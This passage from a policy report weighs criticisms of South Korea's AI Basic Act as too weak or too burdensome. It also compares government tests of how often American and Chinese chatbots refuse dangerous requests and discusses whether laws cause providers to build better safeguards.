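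Taken at face value, the government tests suggest that binding rules do not reliably go with stronger safeguards against crime. China has binding rules on what public chatbots may generate, and the United States has no general federal duty to refuse dangerous requests, yet the American models usually refused more often. Fear of lawsuits, concern for commercial reputation and the developers' own priorities could all explain this. Chinese companies also release more of their best models for anyone to download, which could be another explanation.

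No study appears to have shown that a law caused a provider to build better safeguards against ordinary crime. To show this convincingly, researchers would need to ask a provider's model the same questions before and after a law took effect, using accounts in countries with and without the law. If the answers changed only where the law applied, the law would be a likely cause. If they changed everywhere at once, the researchers would have to determine whether the change came from the law's influence worldwide or from a routine model update.

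### Whether Korea's act is too weak or too heavy

Korean law has drawn opposite criticisms. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min (2025), a privacy lawyer writing about the draft enforcement decree of September 2025, argues that the government made the AI Basic Act largely symbolic. The fines were small, and the ministry intended to postpone them. The ministry had not used its power to add new high-impact fields, and it exempted many companies from separate duties if the original developer had already met its own.

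Later events, such as the long grace period and foreign companies' slowness to appoint representatives, partly support Min. But the grace period does not cover serious cases such as deaths, and a company may comply to protect its reputation or win public contracts.

ITIF fears that the act will burden developers without making AI safer. The think tank calls the self-assessments and reports for high-impact AI "box-ticking paperwork". It wants each ministry to set measurable outcomes for its own field, and Korea's AI safety institute to test systems after release and publish the results. It also considers labels on AI-generated content technically fragile and would make them voluntary.

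In the Korean chapter of the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kyung Sin Park partly agrees with each view. Park doubts that the act is strong regulation, but also argues that Korea's constitution requires such duties to be proportionate to the danger, and that the act's duties are not always proportionate.

These criticisms can all be right, because a law can cost a company a lot without changing its conduct much. Suppose a firm spends $200,000 a year on assessments and reports. It bears that cost whether or not they make its product safer. A competitor that ignores the law risks only a fine of about $21,000, so the burden falls mainly on companies already inclined to comply. Raising the fine would correct this imbalance but would make badly designed duties more expensive. ITIF itself recommends larger penalties for repeated or systemic breaches and lighter treatment of first mistakes.

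Min expects privacy law to provide the real oversight of AI in Korea. The suspension of DeepSeek's downloads supports that prediction, although privacy law gives regulators little power over what a chatbot tells criminals.
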